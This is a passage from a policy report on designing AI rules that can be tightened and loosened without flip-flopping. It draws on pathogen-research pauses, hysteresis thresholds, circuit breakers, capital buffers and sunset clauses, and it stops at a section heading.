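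The dispute over NIH-funded experiments testing whether bird flu could spread between mammals became public in 2011. In the summer of 2014, government laboratories had several accidents. Dozens of workers may have been exposed to anthrax, somebody found old vials of smallpox virus in a storage room, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention shipped a dangerous flu virus by mistake. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) describes these accidents as unrelated to the bird flu studies. But they were evidence that even leading laboratories make mistakes, which matter more when a laboratory holds a virus that could start a pandemic.

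That October, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals through the air. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy, which it hoped to do in less than a year. The government had set a condition for reversal in advance, but the condition was procedural and didn't specify a level of risk at which funding should resume. The pause first affected 18 projects, seven of which later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

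The pause in funding for gain-of-function research lasted 38 months. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted it on December 19, 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services began to review the riskiest proposals before funding them.

Researchers interviewed in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describe disruption well beyond the 18 projects. Christopher Brooke, a virologist, had a grant held up for months although he considered his flu strain low-risk. Another team applied in February 2022 to study mutations in the virus that causes Covid-19. Reviewers rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because the results might no longer be useful after so long. These accounts come from scientists whom the rules restricted, and the department did not discuss the details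 of the rejected proposal.

In May 2024, the Biden administration announced wider reviews of risky pathogen research, prompted by the Covid-19 pandemic and by concern about US-funded studies in Wuhan, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The new policy was due to start on May 6, 2025, but on May 5 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that research institutions had already prepared to comply.

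Trump's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House 2025), gave officials 120 days to write the replacement and directed agencies to suspend funding for dangerous work at least until then. The NIH halted more than 40 grants. At least 22 of them concerned tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on the disease. The American Society for Microbiology (2025) protested on behalf of 40 organizations that the suspensions would hamper work on treatments and diagnostics, and it called some of the research essential to public health.

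The administration released the replacement on July 28, 2026, almost a year late (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars agencies from funding any dangerous gain-of-function research. An independent board will review proposals that might fall into that category, normally within 90 days. The suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the reviews.

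The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who helped lead the 2014 campaign for tighter control, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories are so broad that the policy will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

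After twelve years of changing rules, officials still lack much of the evidence they need to settle the question. The United States has no single record of laboratory accidents, and many institutions don't have to report theirs to anyone outside. Investigators have not established whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. Biologists could test the danger of recombinant DNA on mice, but nobody can safely test how often an enhanced virus would escape and start a pandemic.

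### Which decisions lasted?

| Case | What evidence changed | Who decided | Conditions for reversal stated in advance | Cost of reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Workshops and animal tests reduced the feared risk | Scientists, then the NIH | Partly: precautions would follow the evidence | Small for the relaxation; the earlier caution delayed research |
| German nuclear power | An accident abroad, with little new evidence about German reactors | Parliament, under different coalitions | None | €2.4 billion in compensation; closing reactors early may have cost billions more |
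| US net neutrality | Very little | FCC majorities, then a court | None | Lawsuits and repeated planning; effect on investment disputed |
| US pathogen research | Laboratory accidents and the pandemic, with few data on the experiments themselves | The White House and health agencies | In 2014, a new policy would end the pause | Stalled grants, slow reviews and preparations for a policy that never took effect |

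The cases support half of the proposed lesson fairly well. The NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines in steps and never had to restore the strict ones. But changes of government repeatedly reversed net neutrality rules, and Germany's 2010 extension of nuclear plant lifetimes lasted only months.

Germany's nuclear phase-out after Fukushima shows that a policy made quickly after a shock can last. The government decided within days, and the policy survived three elections and an energy crisis, partly because nearly every party had voted for it and a new coalition had no wish to undo it. It also became harder to reverse each year, as operators let staff go and stopped ordering fuel. The US pause on pathogen research also followed a shock, and the review system that replaced it lasted more than seven years and two changes of president before Trump ordered its replacement.

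Agreement among the people who could reverse a decision explains these outcomes better than the speed or cause of the change does. Experiments can create such agreement, as they did for recombinant DNA, which neither political party had adopted as its issue. On net neutrality, each new FCC majority could reverse the previous one's rules, and no available finding would have persuaded enough people.

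A lasting decision may still be wrong. If Jarvis and colleagues are right, Germany stubbornly kept to an expensive mistake in phasing out nuclear power, and the 2010 extension, which lasted only months, was the better policy. Judging AI rules by how long they last would favor bad rules that are hard to correct.

Four cases can't establish a general rule, especially four well-known ones. If exactly one of the four policies had lasted, there would have been a one-in-four chance of it being the recombinant DNA policy, even if gradual relaxation made no difference. That case also differed from the others in several ways. The feared danger turned out to be small, scientists could test it cheaply, and the people who bore the restrictions helped write them. We can't tell which of these mattered most.

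A fairer test would include gradual relaxations that ended badly. For years, the US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do more of the certification work on their own aircraft, partly because of a good safety record. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Congress tightened the rules again in 2020. As with the space shuttle Challenger, a good record had been weak evidence of safety. The polyoma experiment provided stronger evidence because the scientists tried to produce the harm they feared.

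### How AI differs

Recombinant DNA policy took about eight years to go from a pause to light oversight. OpenAI released its first GPT model only eight years before 2026. Biologists could also spend years studying the same strain of *E. coli* and apply what they learned to thousands of experiments. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a careful finding that one model is safe may be weak evidence that the next one is. The steps in an AI rule would therefore have to depend on tests quick enough to repeat for each new model.

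The direction of change also differs. As biologists learned more, the estimated danger mostly fell, so the DNA guidelines hardly ever had to become stricter. The best AI systems keep gaining abilities, so a government that relaxes a rule because an old danger proved small may need a stricter rule for a new one. The DNA guidelines are poor evidence of how well a graded system works when it has to tighten.

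The NIH also had advantages that AI regulators lack. It paid for much of the research it regulated, so it could attach conditions to grants without a new law. It ran the polyoma experiment with its own scientists and published the results. Private companies pay for most frontier AI development and hold most of the evidence, and they decide what outside testers can see. When OpenAI paused training in September, for example, the company alone judged when it was safe to resume.

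Pathogen research is a closer parallel in this respect. US funding rules have mostly not covered privately funded work, which accounts for about a quarter of the country's research on human pathogens, according to an estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service. Laboratories hold the accident records and have reasons not to publish them. Regulators who depend on such records can write a rule that changes in steps, but may not get the evidence they need to move from one step to the next.

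## How can a threshold be kept from switching back and forth?

When a model's ability is close to a threshold, small testing errors can put the model on either side, even if the regulator has good access to evidence. Engineers have long faced the same problem in devices that turn a fluctuating measurement into "on" or "off".

A thermostat that turned a boiler on below 20 degrees and off above 20 would start and stop it constantly in a room close to that temperature, wasting fuel and wearing out parts. Most thermostats therefore leave a gap, for example by turning the boiler on at 19.5 degrees and off at 20.5. The Schmitt trigger, a circuit that the American scientist Otto Schmitt devised in the 1930s, does the same for electrical signals. If it turns on when a signal rises above 3 volts and off when the signal falls below 2, half a volt of noise cannot make it switch back and forth.

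Both devices have hysteresis. They don't change state while the reading is between the two levels, so their state depends on past readings as well as the current one.

### How switching costs create a gap

Switching costs produced the gap between roughly 5 and 14 percent in the earlier example, and the same reasoning gives a general formula. Let *H* be the harm if the danger is real and no rule applies, *C* the cost of the rule, *K* the switching cost and *p* the probability that the danger is real. Assume that the rule prevents all the harm and costs the same whether or not the danger is real.

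The expected loss is *pH* without the rule and *C* with it. Tightening therefore saves *pH* − *C*, and loosening saves *C* − *pH*. The regulator should tighten only if *pH* − *C* > *K*, loosen only if *C* − *pH* > *K*, and otherwise leave the rule unchanged.

With *H* = 100, *C* = 20 and *K* = 5, the regulator should tighten when the probability is above 25 percent and loosen when it is below 15 percent. If switching caused no losses, both thresholds would be 20 percent. The gap between the thresholds is 2*K*/*H*, so it narrows as the potential harm grows. If *H* were 1,000, the thresholds would be 2.5 and 1.5 percent.

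The gap also depends on how long the regulator expects a new rule to last. Suppose that *H* and *C* are yearly amounts and *K* is a one-time amount for each change. If the regulator expects another reversal after six months, it should tighten only above 30 percent and loosen only below 10 percent. If it expects the rule to last two years, it should tighten above 22.5 percent and loosen below 17.5 percent.

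Tightening and loosening a rule may also have different switching costs. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so lifting a ban on publication is much harder to undo than imposing one. If loosening cost 15 instead of 5 in the original example, the regulator should wait to loosen the rule until the probability fell below 5 percent.

In 1989 Avinash Dixit analyzed a similar choice for a firm that must pay to enter or leave a market. He found that even small costs could create a large gap between the entry and exit thresholds, and that uncertainty about future prices widened it, because a firm that switches gives up the value of waiting. In *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, higher switching costs also tend to widen the gap, but the effect of greater volatility depends on the kind of process behind it. So a regulator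 can't assume that more confusing evidence always justifies a wider gap. Waiting helps much more when the readings are fluctuating around a steady value than when they reflect a lasting jump in ability.

### Twelve tests of a model that does not change

Suppose a model's true capability stays at 50 on some scale. A regulator tests it every quarter for three years, and the scores vary independently around 50 with a standard deviation of 5. The first test determines whether the strict rule applies at the start, and each of the other 11 can change that.

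With a single threshold at 50, every score is equally likely to fall on either side. Each later test has an even chance of changing the rule, so the regulator changes it about 5.5 times in three years, even though the model has not changed. This is the worst case, since only about 2 percent of scores would fall below 50 if the true capability were 60. But a developer whose models keep improving will eventually pass through the worst case, and one that wants to avoid the rule may try to stay just below the threshold.

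Now suppose the rule takes effect above 55 and ends below 45. A score must be more than one standard deviation from the true value to change the rule in either direction, which happens about 16 percent of the time. The expected number of changes falls to about 1.7.

The regulator can also use a confirmation rule, which calls for more than one reading before a change. If the rule requires two consecutive scores above 55 to tighten or two below 45 to loosen, the chance of any change in three years is only about one in five.

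A minimum holding period is a fixed time during which nobody may change a rule back. It limits how often the rule can change, whatever the scores are. With a single threshold at 50 and a holding period of one year after each change, the regulator would change the rule about 2.5 times.

These designs react at different speeds to a real change in capability. Suppose the strict rule is off and the model's capability jumps to 60 just before a test.

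| Design | Average changes in three years at a true capability of 50 | Average tests needed to tighten after a jump to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold at 50 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Single threshold at 50, one-year holding period | 2.5 | 1.0, or 4.0 if the regulator has just loosened the rule |
| Tighten above 55, loosen below 45 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Tighten above 55, loosen below 45, two consecutive scores | 0.2 | 2.6 |

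The gap between 45 and 55 is worthwhile here because it prevents more than two-thirds of the changes and adds only about two weeks to the average delay. The confirmation rule adds more delay. With it, the regulator tightens the rules an average of nearly five months after the first test that could have revealed the jump, and a leading developer may release another model in that time.

The gap would have to be much wider for real measurements. METR's interval for GPT-5's revised time horizon ran from about two to eight hours. If a rule took effect at the top of that interval and ended at the bottom, AI would take about nine months to get from the lower level to the higher one at the pace estimated for 2025.

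The example also assumes that errors are random, so the next test is likely to correct a bad one. Hysteresis helps with such errors, but it offers little protection against a faulty test. If a test suite consistently scores a model too high, both readings will be too high and the confirmation rule will accept the wrong result.

### Ways to shorten the delay

One remedy is to respond to the first alarm with a smaller step. Suppose a modest safeguard costs 4, prevents 40 percent of the harm and costs 1 to introduce or remove. If *H* is 100, the regulator should introduce the safeguard when the probability of danger is above 12.5 percent, while the full rule is not justified until the probability reaches 25 percent.

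Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) suggests that evidence of precursory capabilities, the skills a model must have before it can do something more dangerous, could trigger such steps. Developers would report these skills to government AI institutes as soon as they found them, and could commit to stronger safeguards as a model acquired more of them. This would give regulators earlier warnings, but only if experts have correctly identified what a dangerous ability requires, since a model might develop the ability without the skills they expected.

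Regulators can also retest sooner after an alarm. If the regulator in the example retested within two weeks of any score above 55 or below 45, instead of waiting a quarter, the average delay after the jump would fall from nearly five months to less than two months, but the chance of an unnecessary change in three years would rise from about one in five to one in four. The retest should use new tasks and preferably different testers.

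Another option is to make a rule easier to tighten than to loosen. If one score above 55 is enough to tighten but loosening takes two consecutive scores below 45, the regulator notices the jump after 1.2 tests on average. But this works badly if the true capability stays at 50. Starting from the lax rule, the regulator has an 85 percent chance of tightening at some point in the three years. It would then take an average of 46 quarterly tests, or more than 11 years, to get the two consecutive low scores needed to loosen the rule again.

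Under an asymmetric design, random errors can thus make the strict rule permanent. Reversing the asymmetry would make the lax rule just as hard to leave. A less extreme version would let the regulator loosen after two consecutive scores below 50, which would take about 18 months on average. Quick tightening makes sense when missing a warning could lead to severe damage within months, but the regulator should calculate how long the strict rule is likely to stay in place after a false alarm.

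### Brainard's case for small steps

In 1967, the economist William Brainard gave a different argument for cautious changes. *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (Barlevy, 2010) explains Brainard's model. A central bank wants to keep a variable *y*, such as the gap between inflation and its target, at zero. It observes a disturbance *x* and chooses a response *r*. The result is *y* = *x* − (*k* + *e*)*r* + *u*, where *k* is the average effect of one unit of response, *e* is the bank's error about that effect, and *u* is everything else the bank cannot predict. The terms *e* and *u* are independent and average zero.

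The bank wants to minimize the average of *y*², which equals (*x* − *kr*)² + σ²*r*² plus the variance of *u*, where σ² is the variance of *e*. The best response is *r* = *kx*/(*k*² + σ²).

If the bank knows exactly how its policy works, σ² is zero and it should offset the whole disturbance. If instead *x* is 10, *k* is 1 and the standard deviation of *e* is 0.5, the best response is 8. With a standard deviation of 1, it is only 5. A stronger response corrects more of the problem but also magnifies any mistake about what the policy does. Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, compared responding less under uncertainty to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine whose strength you do not know (*Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy*, 2018). Central bankers still use the idea, and Malhotra lists it among his bank's principles in *Reserve Bank of India's role in India's growth and navigating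 global challenges*.

Uncertainty about the policy's own effect is a reason to respond less, but uncertainty about other influences is not, because the variance of *u* does not appear in the formula. People who quote Brainard in favor of weak AI rules may overlook this distinction. When a capability test is noisy, officials need to estimate the probability of danger carefully, as in the earlier example of two tests, but the noise alone is no reason for a half-measure. Brainard's argument applies when officials doubt that a rule will work, as they might have in the case of Fable 5.

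Powell described two situations in which doing too little does more harm than doing too much. One is when a disaster is possible, such as a financial crisis. The other is when people are losing confidence that the central bank will control inflation, because a weak response could make them doubt it more. Both have counterparts in AI policy. A safeguard half as strong as needed may do nothing to stop a thief from stealing a model, and developers who see regulators respond weakly to the first breach of a threshold will expect the same next time.

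Brainard's formula also requires the policymaker to know the probabilities. Some economists prefer to choose the policy whose worst possible result is least bad. In the example with *H* = 100 and *C* = 20, the worst result is a loss of 100 without the rule and 20 with it. A regulator using this method would adopt the strict rule and keep it as long as any chance of danger remained, however small. But the method can also lead to a cautious response rather than strong action, as Barlevy shows in a version of Brainard's model.

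### China's four-day circuit breaker

Financial markets have used automatic thresholds for decades. A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far in a day, to give investors time to think. China started using one on January 4, 2016. A 5 percent move in the main index, in either direction, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move stopped it for the rest of the day.

The index fell 7 percent on the first day. It fell 7 percent again on January 7, when trading ended half an hour into the morning session, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening, after four trading days. A spokesman said it had done more harm than good, according to *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (Lee and Shen, 2016).

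The two levels were probably too close together. When trading resumed after a 5 percent fall, a further drop of two percentage points would close the market, so anyone who wanted to sell had a reason to hurry. Economists call this a magnet effect, because a nearby threshold pulls prices toward it. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility instead of stabilizing the market. However, economists disagree about how much of the selling the magnet effect explains, because there were only two days of halts to study.

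Lee and Shen attribute the better record of circuit breakers in other countries to thresholds that are typically higher. US markets halt for 15 minutes when prices fall 7 percent and again at 13 percent, and close for the day only at 20 percent. In March 2020, prices reached the first level on four days but never reached the second.

An AI threshold could also have a magnet effect. Under a confirmation rule, a developer whose model scores above 55 could rush to release it before the next quarterly test, after which stricter duties may begin. Wind developers similarly hurried before their tax credit expired. The regulator could prevent this by requiring the developer to delay any wider release until the retest, which would be another reason to retest quickly.

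### Capital buffers and pandemic alerts

Bank regulators designed one of their rules to be slow to tighten and quick to loosen. The countercyclical capital buffer, which the Basel Committee of banking supervisors introduced in 2010, requires banks to hold extra capital when lending is growing dangerously fast, normally up to 2.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets. National authorities give banks up to 12 months' notice of an increase, but a cut takes effect at once so that banks can use the extra capital in a crisis instead of reducing lending to preserve it.

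The Committee suggests a numerical guide that compares total credit, as a share of the economy, with its long-term trend. The guide recommends a buffer when the ratio is more than 2 percentage points above the trend and the normal maximum buffer when it is 10 points above. Officials may depart from the guide if other evidence conflicts with it, so a misleading number does not automatically change the rule.

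In March 2020, the Bank of England cut its buffer requirement for banks from 1 percent to zero and said it expected no increase to take effect before March 2022. Banks could therefore lend without fearing that the requirement would soon return. The Bank announced the next increase in December 2021, with a year's notice. In practice, the expectation served as a minimum holding period, although the Bank could have changed its mind.

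Germany's experience shows the drawback of slow tightening. In 2019 its regulator announced a buffer of 0.25 percent, starting in July 2020. When the pandemic arrived, the regulator canceled the increase before it took effect, so German banks had no domestic buffer to release.

AI rules should usually be quicker to tighten than to loosen, because people most need safeguards against a dangerous model during a crisis. But after a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, defenders might need a restricted model within days. A rule could let officials quickly approve vetted organizations while keeping the model from everyone else.

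Some governments used different criteria for imposing and lifting restrictions during the Covid-19 pandemic. Under Germany's "emergency brake" of April 2021, restrictions began in a district after its seven-day total of new infections had exceeded 100 per 100,000 people for three days in a row. They ended only after the total had stayed below that same level for five working days in a row.

California used different measurements to impose and lift stay-at-home orders. In December 2020, it issued an order for any region where fewer than 15 percent of intensive-care beds were available. Each order lasted at least three weeks. After that, the state would lift it if officials forecast that at least 15 percent of beds would be available four weeks later.

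California used a forecast to end the orders, which let it act before hospitals had recovered but made the decision hard to check. The state lifted the last orders on January 25, 2021, when its own figures still showed no available intensive-care capacity in Southern California. Days earlier, officials had refused to publish the data behind their forecasts. Infections kept falling and the state did not reimpose the orders, so the forecast seems to have been good enough. But vaccination was under way and the winter wave was already receding, so this success is weak evidence that the exit rule would have worked in a less favorable month.

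### Few AI rules have a clear way out

AI policy has focused more on when rules should begin than on how to tell when a restriction is no longer necessary. For example, Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an association of AI developers, lists as an open question how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The average answer was 0.83 for the statement that companies that cannot provide adequate safeguards should pause "until the thresholds are no longer exceeded". This would start and end the pause at the same level, and the survey had no statement on whether the two levels should differ.

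The experts did favor thresholds that allow for measurement errors, for example through safety margins (1.38), and regular retesting (1.41), both of which would make an exit rule work better. Their average answer was exactly zero on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because they considered current risk estimates unreliable. Schuett and colleagues caution that the survey itself may have suggested to respondents that thresholds are desirable, and that its results reflect opinion in 2024.

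The experts were more supportive of setting one level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and another below which it needs no further reduction (0.91). Britain's nuclear industry already has such levels. The yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A plant between the two levels has the same duties whether its risk has risen or fallen, so this is not hysteresis. But AI regulators could use a similar pair of levels as an entry point and an exit point.

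The GovAI paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that risk estimates inform decisions without determining them, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. It describes how companies in other industries use risk thresholds. If the estimated risk is too high, the company adds safeguards, estimates the risk again, and repeats this until the estimate is low enough.

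That procedure makes sense if the safeguards really improve each time. But if the estimates are noisy, a company may pass just by testing often enough. In the earlier example, a model with a true score of 60 has a 16 percent chance of scoring below 55 on one test, but a 50 percent chance of doing so at least once in four tests. With an exit level of 45, the chance in four tests is only about half a percent. A lower exit level therefore protects against repeated attempts as well as switching back and forth. Regulators could also require companies to report every test, including failed ones.

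Article 52 of the EU's AI Act lets a provider ask the Commission to reassess its decision to designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk. The provider must wait at least six months after the decision before asking, and at least another six months if the Commission keeps the designation. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision.

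The waiting period stops companies from continually challenging a designation, but the Commission reassesses models under the same criteria it used to designate them, so the Act has no separate exit level. By the time a provider can request reassessment, it may have replaced the model and have little interest in getting the designation removed. The requirement for new reasons could also cause trouble if the original evidence was wrong, because the provider would have to argue that discovering the error counts as a reason that has arisen since the designation.

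The Digital Services Act, an older EU law, has a clearer exit rule. It places extra duties on online platforms that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission must end a platform's designation if its users stay below that number for an uninterrupted year, so a platform close to the limit can't move in and out of the rules every few months.

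| Rule or restriction | What ends it | Waiting or confirmation period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: designated models | The Commission decides that the model no longer poses systemic risk | Six months before each request |
| EU Digital Services Act: very large platforms | Fewer than 45 million monthly users | One uninterrupted year |
| California Senate Bill 53: duties of large developers | Revenue of $500 million or less in the previous calendar year | None beyond the calendar year |
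| Anthropic's policy: delay while it has a significant lead | A strong argument that it has contained the risk, or the loss of its lead | None |
| OpenAI's September 2026 training pause | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards | None |
| US export controls on Fable 5 | No published condition | None |

California uses a single revenue threshold of $500 million, so a developer close to it could gain and lose duties from one year to the next. This hardly matters for the largest AI companies, whose revenue is far higher.

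Companies have reasons to avoid precise exit rules. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains that developers resist detailed triggers because these limit their freedom under competitive pressure, and that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it. To make plans comparable, he proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in specified situations. The registry could also record the conditions for ending those measures, which would make it harder for a developer to invent a convenient exit condition during a pause.

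Most of the exits in the table depend on something other than a loss of ability, such as better safeguards. If the same safeguard test starts and ends a restriction, the restriction could switch on and off with every jailbreak and repair. A confirmation rule would help. For example, a new safeguard might have to withstand a month of attacks by outside testers before the restriction ended.

Regulators must also decide whether a model's restrictions pass to its successor. If every new model starts without restrictions, a developer can escape a slow exit rule by renaming a slightly modified version. If restrictions pass to every successor, a developer that once triggered an alarm may face stricter duties than a rival whose new model has the same score. The Schmitt trigger treats identical readings differently by design, but a company would have good reason to complain about such treatment. A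 fairer rule would make the successor inherit the restriction only until it had completed its own tests, and would give the developer a fixed date for the result.

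## Do sunset clauses and scheduled reviews keep rules current?

Lawmakers who doubt that a rule will stay current can set a date for it to expire or be reviewed, test it on a small scale, or let an agency change its details without a new law. These options differ most in what happens if nobody acts.

| Device | How it works | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends on a set date unless lawmakers renew it | The rule ends |
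| Review clause | Somebody must re-examine the rule by a set date | The rule continues |
| Experimental law | Different rules apply to some people or places for a limited time, and officials study the results | The ordinary rules return |
| Delegated power to update | An agency may change a number or definition in the law | The old number or definition stays |

Legislatures often fail to act for reasons unrelated to the rule, such as a crowded calendar or a quarrel about something else. Gersen (2007) observes in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in their default, which matters a great deal because passing any law takes so much effort.

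Suppose a legislature has a 40 percent chance of acting by the deadline, and chooses correctly if it does. If it fails to act, a sunset clause ends the rule, which does harm if the rule is still needed, while a review clause keeps the rule, which does harm if it isn't. With the earlier losses of 10 for a missed warning and 1 for a false alarm, the sunset clause is the better default only if there is less than about a 9 percent chance that the rule is still needed. If the threat of expiry doubles the chance that the legislature acts under a sunset clause, to 80 percent, the threshold rises to about 23 percent.

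A sunset clause is therefore a risky choice for a safeguard against severe harm, unless the safeguard is probably obsolete. For a law that removes protection, such as an exemption for a new technology, the same numbers are a reason to include one, because the protection returns if no one renews the law.

### Acting early and learning

The idea is older than the United States government. In 1787 Alexander Hamilton defended the constitutional rule that Congress may fund an army for no more than two years at a time. He argued that legislators would have to debate the army regularly and that the opposition could use each debate to warn the public.

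Gersen adds that temporary laws make it easier to experiment, because legislators commit to less and can use what they learned when they vote again. He thinks such laws are especially suitable for newly recognized risks, when legislators know little and may be reacting to a shock. The risks of advanced AI fit that description well.

The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). A law with a sunset clause usually applies to everyone, so lawmakers must judge afterwards what would have happened without it. An experimental law applies to a limited group or area, so officials can compare the people or places it covers with those it doesn't. She wants lawmakers to decide in advance what they are testing and how they will evaluate it.

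Local experiments would work for some AI rules. A state could require human review of automated hiring decisions in a few counties and compare complaints there with those in other counties. Experiments would not work for a safeguard against AI-designed weapons, because the harm would not stay in the test area and might never occur during the experiment.

### Leverage, routine renewal and uncertainty

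Kysar (2011) replies that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Each deadline also gives interested companies a reason to lobby and politicians a reason to keep them waiting. Gersen acknowledges this danger and concedes that legislators may examine a renewal less carefully than they would a new permanent law. For example, Congress created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance in 2002 for three years, then renewed it four times. It now runs until the end of 2027.

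Ginsburg et al. list duplicated switching costs and lower-quality law among the drawbacks of temporary legislation. Companies pay once to adapt to the law and again if it expires, and drafters may take less care over a law they don't expect to last.

Expiry dates can also make companies hesitate, as they did with the wind tax credit. A developer considering an expensive safeguard a year before the requirement expires has good reason to wait for the vote on renewal. Ranchordás disputes that temporary laws are bad for legal certainty, pointing out that permanent laws also change and that an expiry date at least gives people notice. But that notice covers only the date, so companies still have to guess what the legislature will do.

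### Fifty years of state sunset laws

US states have tested sunset clauses on hundreds of agencies and licensing boards. Colorado passed the first sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had some version by 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*.

*Sunset Commissions* (Center for Effective Government, 2006) describes a 2001 survey of states. Of the 45 that responded, 32 had adopted a sunset process at some point, and half of those 32 had later dropped it. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) lists only five repeals, but it counts inactive and irregular programs separately, which probably explains part of the difference. South Carolina ended its program in 1998 because the reviews cost far more than they saved. Alabama's legislature took on too many reviews at once to do them thoroughly.

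Reviews sometimes end an agency. Richard Kearney (1990) counted 325 state bodies terminated by January 1989. Baugus and Bose looked at 505 more recent reviews in 11 states and found that 104, or 21 percent, ended a board or law. Ohio accounts for most of these because it reviews many small and temporary committees. In the other ten states, about 11 percent of reviews ended a board or law.

Texas has one of the most active programs. If its legislature does not renew an agency, the agency legally ceases to exist but may take up to a year to close, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025). The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports 603 reviews since 1977. Texas abolished 42 agencies and programs outright and abolished another 54 while transferring or merging their work. Together, these make up 16 percent of the reviews.

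The reviews seem to matter more for agencies that survive. Since 2001, the Texas legislature has adopted 80 percent of the commission's recommendations. Baugus and Bose describe a small, unscientific sample of 15 reviews from several states. Seven ended in renewal with significant changes and five in renewal without them.

It is much less clear that the process saves money. The Texas commission claims gains of $1.1 billion, or $17 for each dollar it has received since 1985, but it is judging its own work. A Nevada study cited by Baugus and Bose estimated a higher return for Texas, $27 per dollar, based on forecasts of what each bill would save. They also cite a dissertation by Jonathan Waller, who found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws.

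One recent study links sunset provisions to very large economic gains. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a summary by one of the researchers, reports that adopting sunset provisions was associated with a 27 percent rise in a state's economic output per person within ten years. Quandt and Jones (2026), in *An Iridescent Sunset*, the data release for the same research, put the rise at 59.8 percent. It is hard to believe that reviewing state agencies could raise output this much, and the summary notes that the effect becomes meaningfully smaller when the researchers exclude poorly matched states. Unmeasured differences between the states are a more likely explanation.

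Politicians can also hold up a sunset bill to get something unrelated. In 2017 Dan Patrick, the Texas lieutenant governor, held up a bill that the state's medical board needed to survive because he wanted a special session on other issues, including which bathrooms transgender people could use. Lawmakers met that summer and saved the board, but the bathroom bill failed. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which wants smaller government, complains that interest groups use these must-pass bills to expand agencies instead of closing them.

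### Surveillance powers that kept expiring

Congress has attached expiry dates to some of the most contested powers in US law. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it passed the PATRIOT Act with 16 provisions that would expire in 2005. After a short extension, it renewed them in 2006 and made 14 permanent.

One of the remaining provisions, Section 215, let the government demand business records. Congress extended it four times between 2009 and 2011 without changing it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government had used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. At the next deadline, in June 2015, the provision lapsed for a day before Congress restored it with a ban on bulk collection. It expired again in March 2020, and Congress has not revived it.

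The early renewals support Kysar, because a leak revealed the most important fact about the program and the deadlines did not. But once reformers had that information, the 2015 deadline gave them bargaining power, since the program's supporters needed their votes. A sunset clause can force a decision, but it can supply the evidence for a good one only if the law also requires officials to disclose what they are doing.

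Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad, has followed a similar course. Congress created it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) reports that in April 2026 lawmakers could agree only on short extensions, one of them for ten days. The article was published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that wants the FBI to get warrants before searching for Americans' messages. Section 702 expired for the first time on June 12.

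The dispute was partly about that warrant requirement, which is a proper subject for a sunset debate. But Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) also describes demands that had little to do with how well the program works. Democrats refused to vote for renewal until the Senate confirmed a permanent intelligence director, and President Trump said he would approve it only together with an unrelated elections bill.

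The lapse changed less than its opponents had feared. A special court had approved the program in March for another year, and the government has kept collecting under that approval, although nobody has tested in court whether this is legal. By mid-July lawmakers had largely moved on to other business.

This shows how hard it is to design a useful default. Legislators will renew a law whatever the review finds if its expiry would be a disaster, but the deadline gives them little reason to act if expiry would change almost nothing. The Archbridge summary concludes that sunsets work only when the threat of expiry is credible. For a power that a government depends on, that means accepting a real chance of losing it.

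### A cybersecurity law that nobody could update

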